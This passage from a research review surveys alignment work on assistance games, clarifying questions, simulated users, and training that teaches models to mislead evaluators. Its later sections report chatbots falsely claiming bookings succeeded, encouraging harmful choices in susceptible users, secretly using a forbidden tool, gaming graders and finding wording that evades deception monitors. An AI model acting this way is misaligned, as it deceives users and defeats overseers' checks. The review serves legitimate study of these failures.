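| System 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| System 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent should always wait. The person allows the code on 2.0 and stops it otherwise, for an average of 1 point. If the person sees the full number, the agent should run type A immediately and wait only for type B, which averages 1.33 points. The person then knows that any code the agent waits on is type B, so they can allow it on 1.1 and stop it on 1.0. If the agent waited for both types, the person couldn't tell them apart, and the average would fall to 1.17.

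Limited communication can also make the agent defer less. But if it can tell the person everything it has observed, there is always a best plan in which it defers every time.

By definition, these plans give the person the highest average reward. Garber and colleagues still worry about them because the reward in the model may not capture everything the person cares about, and the off switch is there partly for such cases. They prove by example that these effects are possible, but they don't know how often similar situations arise in practice.

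### Changing the agent's mind in one move

A person may also be unable to steer an agent that is willing to learn from them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a small building task. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

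Let b be the probability that the robot gives to the wide shape. The person puts a block at the side. If they want the wide shape, they had to do this. If they want the tall one, they could equally well have started on top, so the chance of this move was one half. By Bayes' rule, the robot's new belief in the wide shape is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b was 20%, it is now 33%. The robot still gives the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, that probability rises to 100% and the robot completes the tall shape. If b starts below one third, the person can't get the wide shape whatever they do. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes that they never make a mistake.

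The robot's error is to interpret the move as if the person were working alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac correct it with one more round of reasoning:

1. A person who wants the tall shape can start on top, which leaves the robot in no doubt.
2. Starting at the side would be slightly worse for that person, because the robot might then make the wrong choice.
3. A person who thinks about how the robot will respond would therefore start at the side only if they wanted the wide shape.

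A robot that reasons this way treats a block at the side as a clear request for the wide shape, however unlikely it thought that shape was before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot corrigible because the person can steer it to either goal from any starting belief. They proved that one such round gives the best possible pair of policies whenever each goal has its own signal and sending the signal doesn't slow the work. Their method can check this condition quickly, but it doesn't yet handle tasks where one action must signal several goals.

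The result still depends on the person knowing the convention. Suppose 80% of people want the tall shape, and everyone builds without thinking about what the robot will infer. The first robot always ends up with the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. The second is right only 60% of the time, because it misreads the half of tall-shape builders who happen to start at the side. If people have learned the convention, the second robot is right every time, while the first is still right 80% of the time.

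## Training language models to ask what the user wants

In an assistance game, an agent has a reason to ask what the person wants, but chatbots often guess instead. Suppose a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won. The user could mean the university's men's team or its women's team. If the chatbot asks which one, that reply gives the user no information. The benefit comes one turn later, when the chatbot gives the right number.

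In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that models guess what the user wants instead of asking because of how ratings are usually collected. Raters see the conversation so far and rank candidates for the next reply only. A clarifying question looks unfinished next to a complete and confident answer, and raters never score the later reply that the question would have improved.

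They proposed that raters should answer the model's clarifying question, read its next reply, and then judge whether the conversation gave them what they wanted. Several raters who interpreted the original request differently would do this, and the training label would mark whichever option satisfied the most raters as preferred. In a tie, the direct answer would be preferred, so that the model didn't learn to ask needlessly.

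Zhang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters. They first taught three small language models to ask a question before every answer, then trained them to ask better questions. Training with a reward model fitted to 3.8 million ratings of single replies changed the accuracy of the final answers by −0.6 to +2.4 points out of 100. Training with labels based on the outcome of the conversation raised it by 5 to 7 points. So ratings of single replies are poor at picking out useful questions. The comparison couldn't test whether they also make models ask too rarely, because every model in it always asked.

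### When a question is worth asking

Always asking is also a bad policy, since questions take up the user's time. Decision theory weighs the two sides by the value of information, which is the expected gain from acting on the answer minus the cost of asking:

V(q) = E[ max E(U(y) | a) ] − max E(U(y)) − c

Here q is the question, a is the user's answer, y is an action the agent might take, U(y) is its value to the user, and c is the cost of asking. Each maximum is over the agent's possible actions, and the outer average is over the answers the user might give. Some authors leave c out of the definition and subtract it afterwards. The agent should ask the question if V is positive.

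Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user means the men's team. The right number is worth 10 points and the wrong one is worth nothing. Guessing the men's team is worth 7 points on average, and answering after a clear reply is worth 10, so asking gains 3 points. If the question takes 1 point's worth of the user's time and patience, the chatbot should ask. If the user is driving and it takes 4 points' worth, the chatbot should guess.

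The model could also give both numbers. If this longer answer loses 2 points for inconveniencing the user, it is worth 8, which is better than guessing but worse than asking a question that loses 1 point.

The calculation changes again if the user can correct a wrong guess. Suppose each correction lowers the score by 2 points. Guessing then scores an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, compared with 9 for asking first. The user can correct a wrong guess about a basketball question, but a correction would come too late if the agent had deleted the wrong files.

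A question can be very informative and still have no value. Suppose the chatbot thinks it equally likely that the user needs the number for a quiz or for an essay. Asking which would provide 1 bit of information, more than the 0.88 bits from asking about the team, but only the team affects the right answer.

### Putting a price on questions

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to adjust to different costs. The assistant may answer directly, ask a question first, or cover several meanings in one answer. Its prompt states two prices, and its reward is

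accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

with accuracy measured from 0 to 100. If a question would raise the expected accuracy by more than α points, asking it increases the reward.

Two copies of Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model played the user and the assistant. Only the copy playing the user was given the intended meaning. For each question and pair of penalties, the procedure sampled many conversations and found which sequence of moves had the highest average reward across the possible meanings. The assistant then learned to imitate the best conversations that followed this sequence. Averaging kept the assistant from learning to guess just because one guess happened to be right.

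On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, the trained assistant earned an average reward of 6.6. A version trained only to give better direct answers earned 3.6, and the original model, prompted to reason about the penalties, earned −20.1. On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the trained assistant earned 54.3, compared with 45.5 for the best alternative, which always asked.

The share of conversations in which each model asked a question shows how it responded to the price:

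| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty for asking rose. The trained model responded sensibly to penalties that were not used in training. Someone still has to set the penalties, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring them from a user's behaviour to later work.

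### A reward for learning about the user

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded questions for what the answers revealed. They used τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks such as exchanging an order or changing a flight. A small model called the clarifier, with 1.7 billion parameters, works alongside the agent. After each action the agent takes in the company's database, the clarifier decides whether to ask the customer something. Its reward is

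R = (1/L) [ log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation) ]

where "goal" is a written description of what the customer really wants, L is its length in tokens (words or parts of words), and P is the probability that the clarifier itself gives to that description. Staying silent earns exactly zero.

In one case, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones, using a gift card. Asking her to confirm the exchange scored −0.05 because she only repeated herself, while asking how she wanted to pay scored 0.65 because she named the gift card. That answer made each token of the true goal about 1.9 times as probable, on average.

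With an eight-billion-parameter model as the agent, the success rate without a clarifier was 15.4%. An untrained clarifier asked 4.2 questions per task and lowered the rate to 14.9%, while the trained clarifier asked 1.3 and raised it to 17.8%. When Deng and colleagues replaced the information reward with an AI judge's opinion of each question, the rate was 13.2%. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%.

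These gains are modest, but there was little room for larger ones. Even when the simulated customer explained everything in the first message, the eight-billion-parameter agent succeeded only 18% of the time, so most of its failures were not caused by missing information about what the customer wanted.

In preliminary experiments, the clarifier soon learned to repeat vague questions, such as whether the customer would like to provide any additional information, because each one earned a high reward. The benchmark's simulated customer is a language model that has the full instructions and reveals them gradually, and it responded to these questions by disclosing the next part of the goal. The habit failed on more complex tasks that required a precise question, and the conversations fell into unnatural loops.

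Deng and colleagues therefore trained the clarifier with a stricter simulated customer, which gives details only when a question is specific and relevant. It answers a vague question with something like "No, that's all" or asks the clarifier to be more specific. The researchers returned to the ordinary simulated customer for the final tests.

A model can therefore game a reward for learning about the user. The reward here measured what its designers intended, since every vague question did make the customer's true goal more predictable. But the clarifier had learned to get one particular simulated customer to talk instead of learning to work out what was missing, and a real customer might have just said no to the same questions.

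The stricter customer prevents this exploit, but it also builds in its designers' opinion of what makes a good question. Asking whether there is anything else you should know is sometimes sensible, but a clarifier trained this way cannot learn when. The reward also requires a written record of the customer's true goal, which exists in a benchmark but not in an ordinary conversation. The reward gives credit for any detail in that record, even if the agent didn't need it.

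### Counting only information that changes the outcome

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that values a question by how much it should improve the result. The paper models the exchange as a conversational assistance game, in which the user and the agent take turns and the user's effort in reading and writing messages reduces their shared reward. In one version the agent's answer ends the conversation, while in another the user can reject the answer and send a correction.

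REVOIR needs no training. On the question-answering task, a language model goes through these steps before each reply:

1. It proposes five possible intents and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It drafts five questions, simulates the answer that a user with each intent would give, and estimates how good its own reply would then be.
3. It asks the best of these questions if doing so is worth more, after costs, than answering at once.

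Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a variant that maximised information gain instead. With an eight-billion-parameter model and a generous word limit, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation and scored 0.553 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. The variant asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.536. Answering directly scored 0.495.

When users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, while the variant asked 8.5 questions and received 1.7 corrections. REVOIR asked fewer questions because it factored in that corrections would fix some of its mistakes. The differences in correctness are small, though. When the answer ended the conversation, a cruder method that took a vote among 20 candidate replies scored 0.564, using over three times as much computation.

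The advantage was larger in a simulated kitchen, where the agent prepared meals for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR did about as well as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

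REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one.

General reasoning ability did not produce the same behaviour. When GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort was set above low, it asked very few questions, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered directly and did better than any of the methods that asked questions. When a user wanted to know who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions. The scoring did not penalise length, so covering every meaning was an easy way to do well. The reward used by Berant and colleagues would have penalised the extra words.

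### Recovering what the user left out

An assistant can also be rewarded for how much of a request's missing detail it recovers by asking questions. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues applied this idea to image generation in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026). They took long descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user with the full description answered the assistant's questions but volunteered nothing. The assistant then wrote a description for an image generator, and its reward was the share of hidden details that an AI judge found in that description.

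Some hidden details are easy to guess, so the procedure made 32 attempts at each request and reinforced those that recovered more details than the average attempt. This rewards asking good questions rather than recovering details that every attempt would have got right.

When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of those details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could not ask any questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained model 14.8%, so the improvement came from its questions rather than from better guessing.

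Pranav M R and colleagues also trained a version with impatient users, who could stop answering at any point. They expected it to learn to ask the most valuable questions early. But in tests with impatient users, this version recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users. Neither version learned when to stop asking questions. When they could choose when to stop, they generally asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

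### From simulated users to people

Simulated users answered the questions in all of these experiments, which fits a proposal by Laidlaw and colleagues to train assistants with language models that play users. The vague questions are an example of what can go wrong if a simulated user behaves unlike a person, so it matters how much the two differ.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer in τ-Bench with 31 simulated customers dealing with the same agent. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated customers. People sent short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite 15% of the time, compared with 49%. Simulated customers tended to supply many details at once and to change approach quietly when something went wrong. This behavior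 makes an agent look more capable than it is. It probably also makes clarifying questions look less valuable, because fewer details are missing.

The benchmark's measure of success is also doubtful. It automatically compares the final state of the database with an expected one. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. So the higher success rate that Deng and colleagues report may not mean that customers would be more satisfied.

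The choice of simulated customer affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, and the agent's success rate moved from 67.0% to 75.9%. That difference is more than twice the average gain from the trained clarifier. The clarifier experiments used the same simulated customer with and without the clarifier, so the comparison was fair, but the gain might be different with another simulated customer.

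The errors also vary between groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American participants who spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% with those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The results with simulated customers differed from those with Standard American English speakers by 11.7 points on average, and from those with African American Vernacular English speakers by 20.3 points. Questions that work well on simulated customers could therefore be least effective for the groups that the simulation represents least accurately.

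Telling simulated users to be curt isn't enough to make them realistic. When Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt based on their findings, some of the simulated users' habits became more human, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then checking the conclusions with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

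Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made a limited check of this kind by asking nine people to read recorded conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. People accepted 64 of the 71 answers that the simulated user had accepted, but rejected only eight of the 18 that it had rejected. Several of the answers people accepted looked fine but conflicted with the meaning they were supposed to have in mind. Real users might therefore fail to make some of the corrections that REVOIR relies on.

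The best evidence that the training carries over comes from an experiment by Pranav M R and colleagues with 76 people. In each of 456 rounds, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. Both the trained and untrained assistants kept asking until the person stopped them, so the experiment tested which questions they asked but not whether they asked at the right times.

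| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph (maximum similarity 1) | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got closer to the photograph with fewer answers and in less time, although they read and wrote more words. The gain in similarity was nearly twice as large but still small, and the experiment did not measure whether people were more satisfied. The simulated users in this assistant's training answered every question, but people stopped after about three on average. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they feel they have said enough.

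The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew what they were trying to get. But someone who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast may have no view about the table until the assistant asks, and the question may then help form the preference that the assistant records.

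## Misleading and changing the people who give feedback

Training an AI on people's approval can teach it to mislead them about its work or to change what they want. Either is more serious than asking a question that helps a user decide what to put on the breakfast table, which does little harm.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the first of these with real evaluators. In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a puzzle. For the questions, the researchers trained against two reward models, one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena and one to people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each puzzle, because students in a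 pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

People then judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes for each question. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
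|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of correct outputs barely changed. In the second row, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

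Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself, for instance by first defending one answer and then ending with the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. The trained programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on tests. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same puzzle passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

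### A disputed experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports serious problems in this work's code, which they found while trying to build on it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the model received only the first 482 during training. When GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages, it rated 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. Neither the model nor its grader could usually identify the right answer, so training could reward little except persuasive arguments. In the repeat runs, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

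Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer model (Meta's Llama 3.1) and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but one of their own checks shows that this claim is too strong. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, the new model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The choice of model or the written reasoning must have mattered too. They also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and they re-ran only one of the three versions. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

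Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They argued that many developers shorten texts to save computation, and that a reward model that isn't given the passage stands in for people who have no time to check a long article. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a test of weak graders, but it doesn't support the paper's original description of the setup as standard practice. The human judgments still show that training a model against a grader that can't check the facts can make its wrong answers more convincing to people who are able to check them.

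### Learning which users to mislead

Companies can also train on ratings from their own users, which are free and reflect what customers like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They then used the updated chatbot in the next round.

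In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. This closely resembles the hidden installation failures in the theory of deceptive inflation. In another setting, users described a temptation such as taking drugs, and some gave the chatbot good ratings when it encouraged them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the chatbot had almost never shown it at the start.

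The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting susceptible. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the other 98% suitable advice. It recognised the susceptible users from background information about their character, even when this information did not describe them as gullible.

A simple calculation shows why approval favours this behaviour. Suppose two users in a hundred reward encouragement and punish sound advice, and the rest do the opposite. Each good rating counts as 1 and each bad one as −1:

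| What the chatbot does | Total rating from 100 users |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | −96 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 96 |
| Encourages the two and advises the rest | 100 |

Harming a small minority adds only 4 points to the total, so it would barely show in average ratings. But in conversations with susceptible users, the difference between the two responses is as large as it is for anyone else, and training can act on that difference once the chatbot can distinguish the groups. A paid evaluator is usually harder to target, because the model has no information about that individual and can use only tricks that work on most people.

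The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, and they showed no change at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

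Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The users were simulated, though, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble and wrote the prompts that made these users reward bad advice. The results therefore show what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the evidence from Wen and colleagues, accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems.

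### Successful learning with the wrong target

All of these models learned what people would approve. The programming model had trained against two simple tests per puzzle and then passed tests that the students invented later, so it had generalised well about how people check programs. The chatbot worked out from a few details which kind of reply each user would like, which is also how a helpful assistant would discover whether a reader wants three lines or three pages.

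Wen and colleagues also ran a version that rewarded answers for actually being correct. Correctness then improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. The learning algorithm could therefore find better behaviour when the reward favoured it.

Results from newer models are less uniform. In a 2026 study of agentic deception, Li and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with rewards based only on the final outcome. In a question-answering task, the agents had access to a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. They used it on fewer than 1% of questions before training and on at least 99.7% afterwards. The agents presented the result as an ordinary web search on only 5–15% of questions, so they were mostly breaking a rule that nobody checked, without explicitly giving a false account of what they had done.

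In a second task, the agent played a professional who had made a mistake or had a secret aim, and a user asked about it. A reward model scored the reply:

| Model | Deceptive replies before training | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 88.3% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 80.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 69.0% | 30.9% |

Li and colleagues write that training pushed deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks, but these figures contradict that. The results varied widely, so the fall for the largest model may be partly noise. Training on what a grader can see doesn't always increase deception, because the effect depends on which replies the grader favours.

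### Changing what a person wants

If an assistant changes what a person wants, that person may never withdraw their good rating, as someone wrongly told they had a plane ticket would at the airport. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. If training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries about health pleases her more than encouraging good habits, so that she ends up eating fast food and is truly satisfied.

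If the assistant changed what Alice wants without saying anything false, she could read a complete record of its work and still approve. Neither showing her more nor correcting for her beliefs would solve the problem, because her later judgment would accurately reflect what she now wants.

An agent can also have a reason to steer what it learns without changing anybody. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. After a complete history h of actions and observations, the learning process gives each possible reward function R a probability, P(R | h). They define two properties:

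- The process is **unriggable** if the agent can't change, on average, the reward function it will end up with. Write e(h) for the average of the reward functions weighted by P(R | h). From any point onward, the expected value of e(h) must then be the same for every policy.
- The process is **uninfluenceable** if it only discovers facts about the world that determine the right reward function. Formally, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where the sum runs over the possible environments μ.

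Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones can still be influenced. In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent which career to follow and adopts the answer as their goal. The goal of becoming a banker is easy to satisfy and yields 10 points, while the goal of becoming a doctor yields 1. The type of process depends on what the parents would say:

| The parents' answers | What asking does | Type of process |
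|---|---|---|
| They always agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Reveals a fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently | Can decide the goal, but favours neither career | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor, and the child knows this | Lets the child choose the goal | Riggable |

In the last case, the child asks the mother and gets 10 points. If asking her also loses a point under either goal, the child still asks her, because 9 points is more than the 1 point available from asking the father. Following the same career without asking her would have scored one point more under either goal, so the child gives up a point only to make the easier goal the one that counts.

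Unriggable learning can go badly wrong too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two rewards, so that playing white earns it the reward for a black win, and vice versa. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the program earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

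Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of the career example, with a 0.1-point deduction per step. When both parents would have said doctor, the agent avoided them. With the career still undecided, it went straight for the banker's money and counted this as half of 10 points, minus 0.1, or 4.9. By the correct standard it earned −0.1, and it could have earned 0.9 by going for the doctor's stethoscope. An assistance game avoids this incentive if its assumptions hold, because the human's goal is fixed before the agent acts, so asking about the goal can reveal it but not change it.

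Armstrong and colleagues propose having the agent pursue the goal it would have learned by following some fixed default behaviour, such as going straight to the mother. Its actual behaviour then can't alter the answer. But people can't easily revise the goal later, because a process that they can modify while it runs will, according to Armstrong and colleagues, almost certainly be riggable. Designers would also have to define in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

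### Whose judgment should count

The policy can't change how a frozen reward model scores responses during a training run. But the reward model learned from judgments people made after reading responses, so a response that persuades readers can still score well. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF for language models therefore resembles judging an interaction by what the person thinks at the end.

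They represent the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at time t by θₜ, which the AI's actions can change. The same event then has a different reward, R_θ, depending on which version of the person judges it. In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob. The first exposure turns him into a believer and is worth −100 to him as he was. Each later one is worth 100 to the believer. If doing nothing counts as 0 and the AI judges each step by Bob's view at that moment, n exposures are worth

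−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

The AI therefore gains by converting Bob in any interaction longer than two steps. Other choices of judge lead to different behaviour:

| Who judges | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him if there are more than two steps |
| Bob at the end | Converts him even in a single step |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a believer if he began as one |
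| Every possible Bob, with a veto over anything worse than inaction | Does nothing |

Relying on a person's original wishes doesn't reliably prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one even though he rates every step at −10.

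A shorter planning horizon would protect Bob, since converting him increases the reward only after some time. But it would encourage clickbait, which pleases readers at first and reduces their trust later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, and each one either permitted influence that people might object to or was too cautious to be useful in some cases.

Mathematics alone can't determine which kinds of influence are acceptable. The numbers in Bob's example would also fit someone who dreads exercise, starts under pressure from a coach and comes to love it. Many people would welcome that change but object to Bob's. A developer has to make this moral judgment before training can reward acceptable influence.

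### Feedback after the consequences

One remedy for misleading advice is to delay the rating until the person knows how the advice turned out. Waiting for real consequences is slow and can be harmful, so *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) proposes simulating them. In its main experiment, a customer who can't see the features of three products questions a shopping chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the required resolution, before an evaluator compares the conversations.

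The researchers measured the true value of a purchase separately. Buying nothing was worth 0 and buying an unsuitable product −1. A suitable product was worth the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. For a Llama 2 chatbot with seven billion parameters, with ratings also on a scale from −1 to 1, the results were:

| Feedback during training | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
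| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings earned almost perfect scores while customers mostly bought things that did not meet their needs.

A language model had supplied the training feedback, so the researchers also had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After people learned whether their purchase met the requirement, satisfaction fell to 2.65 for the first chatbot and was 3.71 for the second. The average regret rate, based on whether buyers decided to keep or return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

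The paper also has a theorem about how far ahead an evaluator must see. Rewards beyond N steps can change the comparison between two interactions by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (range of the reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range over 1 point, this limit is 9 points when the evaluator sees no further steps, about 1.1 after 20 and 0.05 after 50. The theorem is about outcomes that the evaluator has correctly observed. It therefore supports waiting longer, but doesn't guarantee that a simulated outcome is right.

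The researchers argue that errors in the simulator are relatively harmless because the chatbot's words can't change them. The chatbot therefore can't cheat by causing errors, but it could still learn to recommend products that the simulator consistently overrates. This is more of a concern when the simulator is weak or the outcome is hard to predict.

Hindsight is also limited to what the simulation includes. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The trained chatbot said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The outcome showed only that the $950 model had them, so the evaluator had no reason to object. By the paper's measure, this purchase was worth 0.81 instead of 1.

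The method assumes the person's preferences stay fixed. It would help with the false plane ticket, but a simulated Alice who had lost interest in healthy food would also approve of the assistant in hindsight.

### A monitor that learns alongside the agent

Li and colleagues leave the evaluator's limited view in place and add two other AI models. The agent does the task and earns a reward for the visible result. The monitor reads the whole record of what the agent did and either describes a deception or reports that there was none. The verifier checks this report. A correct accusation earns the monitor a point, a correct all-clear earns 0, and anything else loses a point. The agent's payoff is

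reward for the visible result − λ × (score for a verified accusation)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. They call the arrangement an evaluation-side partially observable game. Its solution is a pair of strategies in which the monitor always makes the report that the verifier will score highest, and the agent does as well as it can against that monitor.

Li and colleagues proved that, with a perfect verifier, every such solution has a monitor that exposes all deception and an agent that doesn't deceive. The result requires that some honest policy achieves the highest true return and that the expected penalty for deception exceeds the advantage gained from it. If cheating adds 1 point and the monitor catches it 80% of the time, the penalty λ has to be above 1.25. They say any λ above 1 is enough for rewards between 0 and 1, but that is true only if the monitor catches every case.

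The verifier in the experiments was a fixed Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters. It first checked, using simple text matching, that the passages the monitor quoted appeared in the record, then judged whether they supported the accusation. Without the text matching, it approved about half of the false accusations, and the agent used the forbidden tool almost every time.

With the full method, deceptive replies in the role-playing task fell to 6–9% for the three models, and use of the forbidden tool fell to essentially zero. The agents also answered 38–47% of questions correctly without the tool, up from 16–33% before any training. A monitor with only three billion parameters worked about as well on the largest agent.

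Continuing to train the monitor made a large difference. When the monitor stayed fixed, 22–97% of the role-playing replies were still deceptive. With another fixed monitor, deception fell at first and then rose sharply, because the agent found wording that the monitor didn't flag and training reinforced it. Some agents blamed their mistakes on unrelated causes, and others admitted a malicious act but presented it as an accident.

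The theorem allows an imperfect verifier only if its expected score is off by less than half a point on every possible report. Li and colleagues checked this using average error rates, which can be low even if the verifier is badly wrong about a few kinds of case. Those are the cases that an agent in training is most likely to find, and the verifier, unlike the monitor, doesn't adapt.

The method also needs evidence of deception in the record. It works well when the AI uses a forbidden tool, because that leaves a trace, but less clearly when the AI uses a subtle fallacy that neither the monitor nor the verifier recognises. The AI judges used by Williams and colleagues often failed to recognise the chatbot's gentler attempts to steer users. And if an assistant soothed Alice's worries using only true statements, the monitor would have no deception to report.

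## Models that learn what the grader rewards

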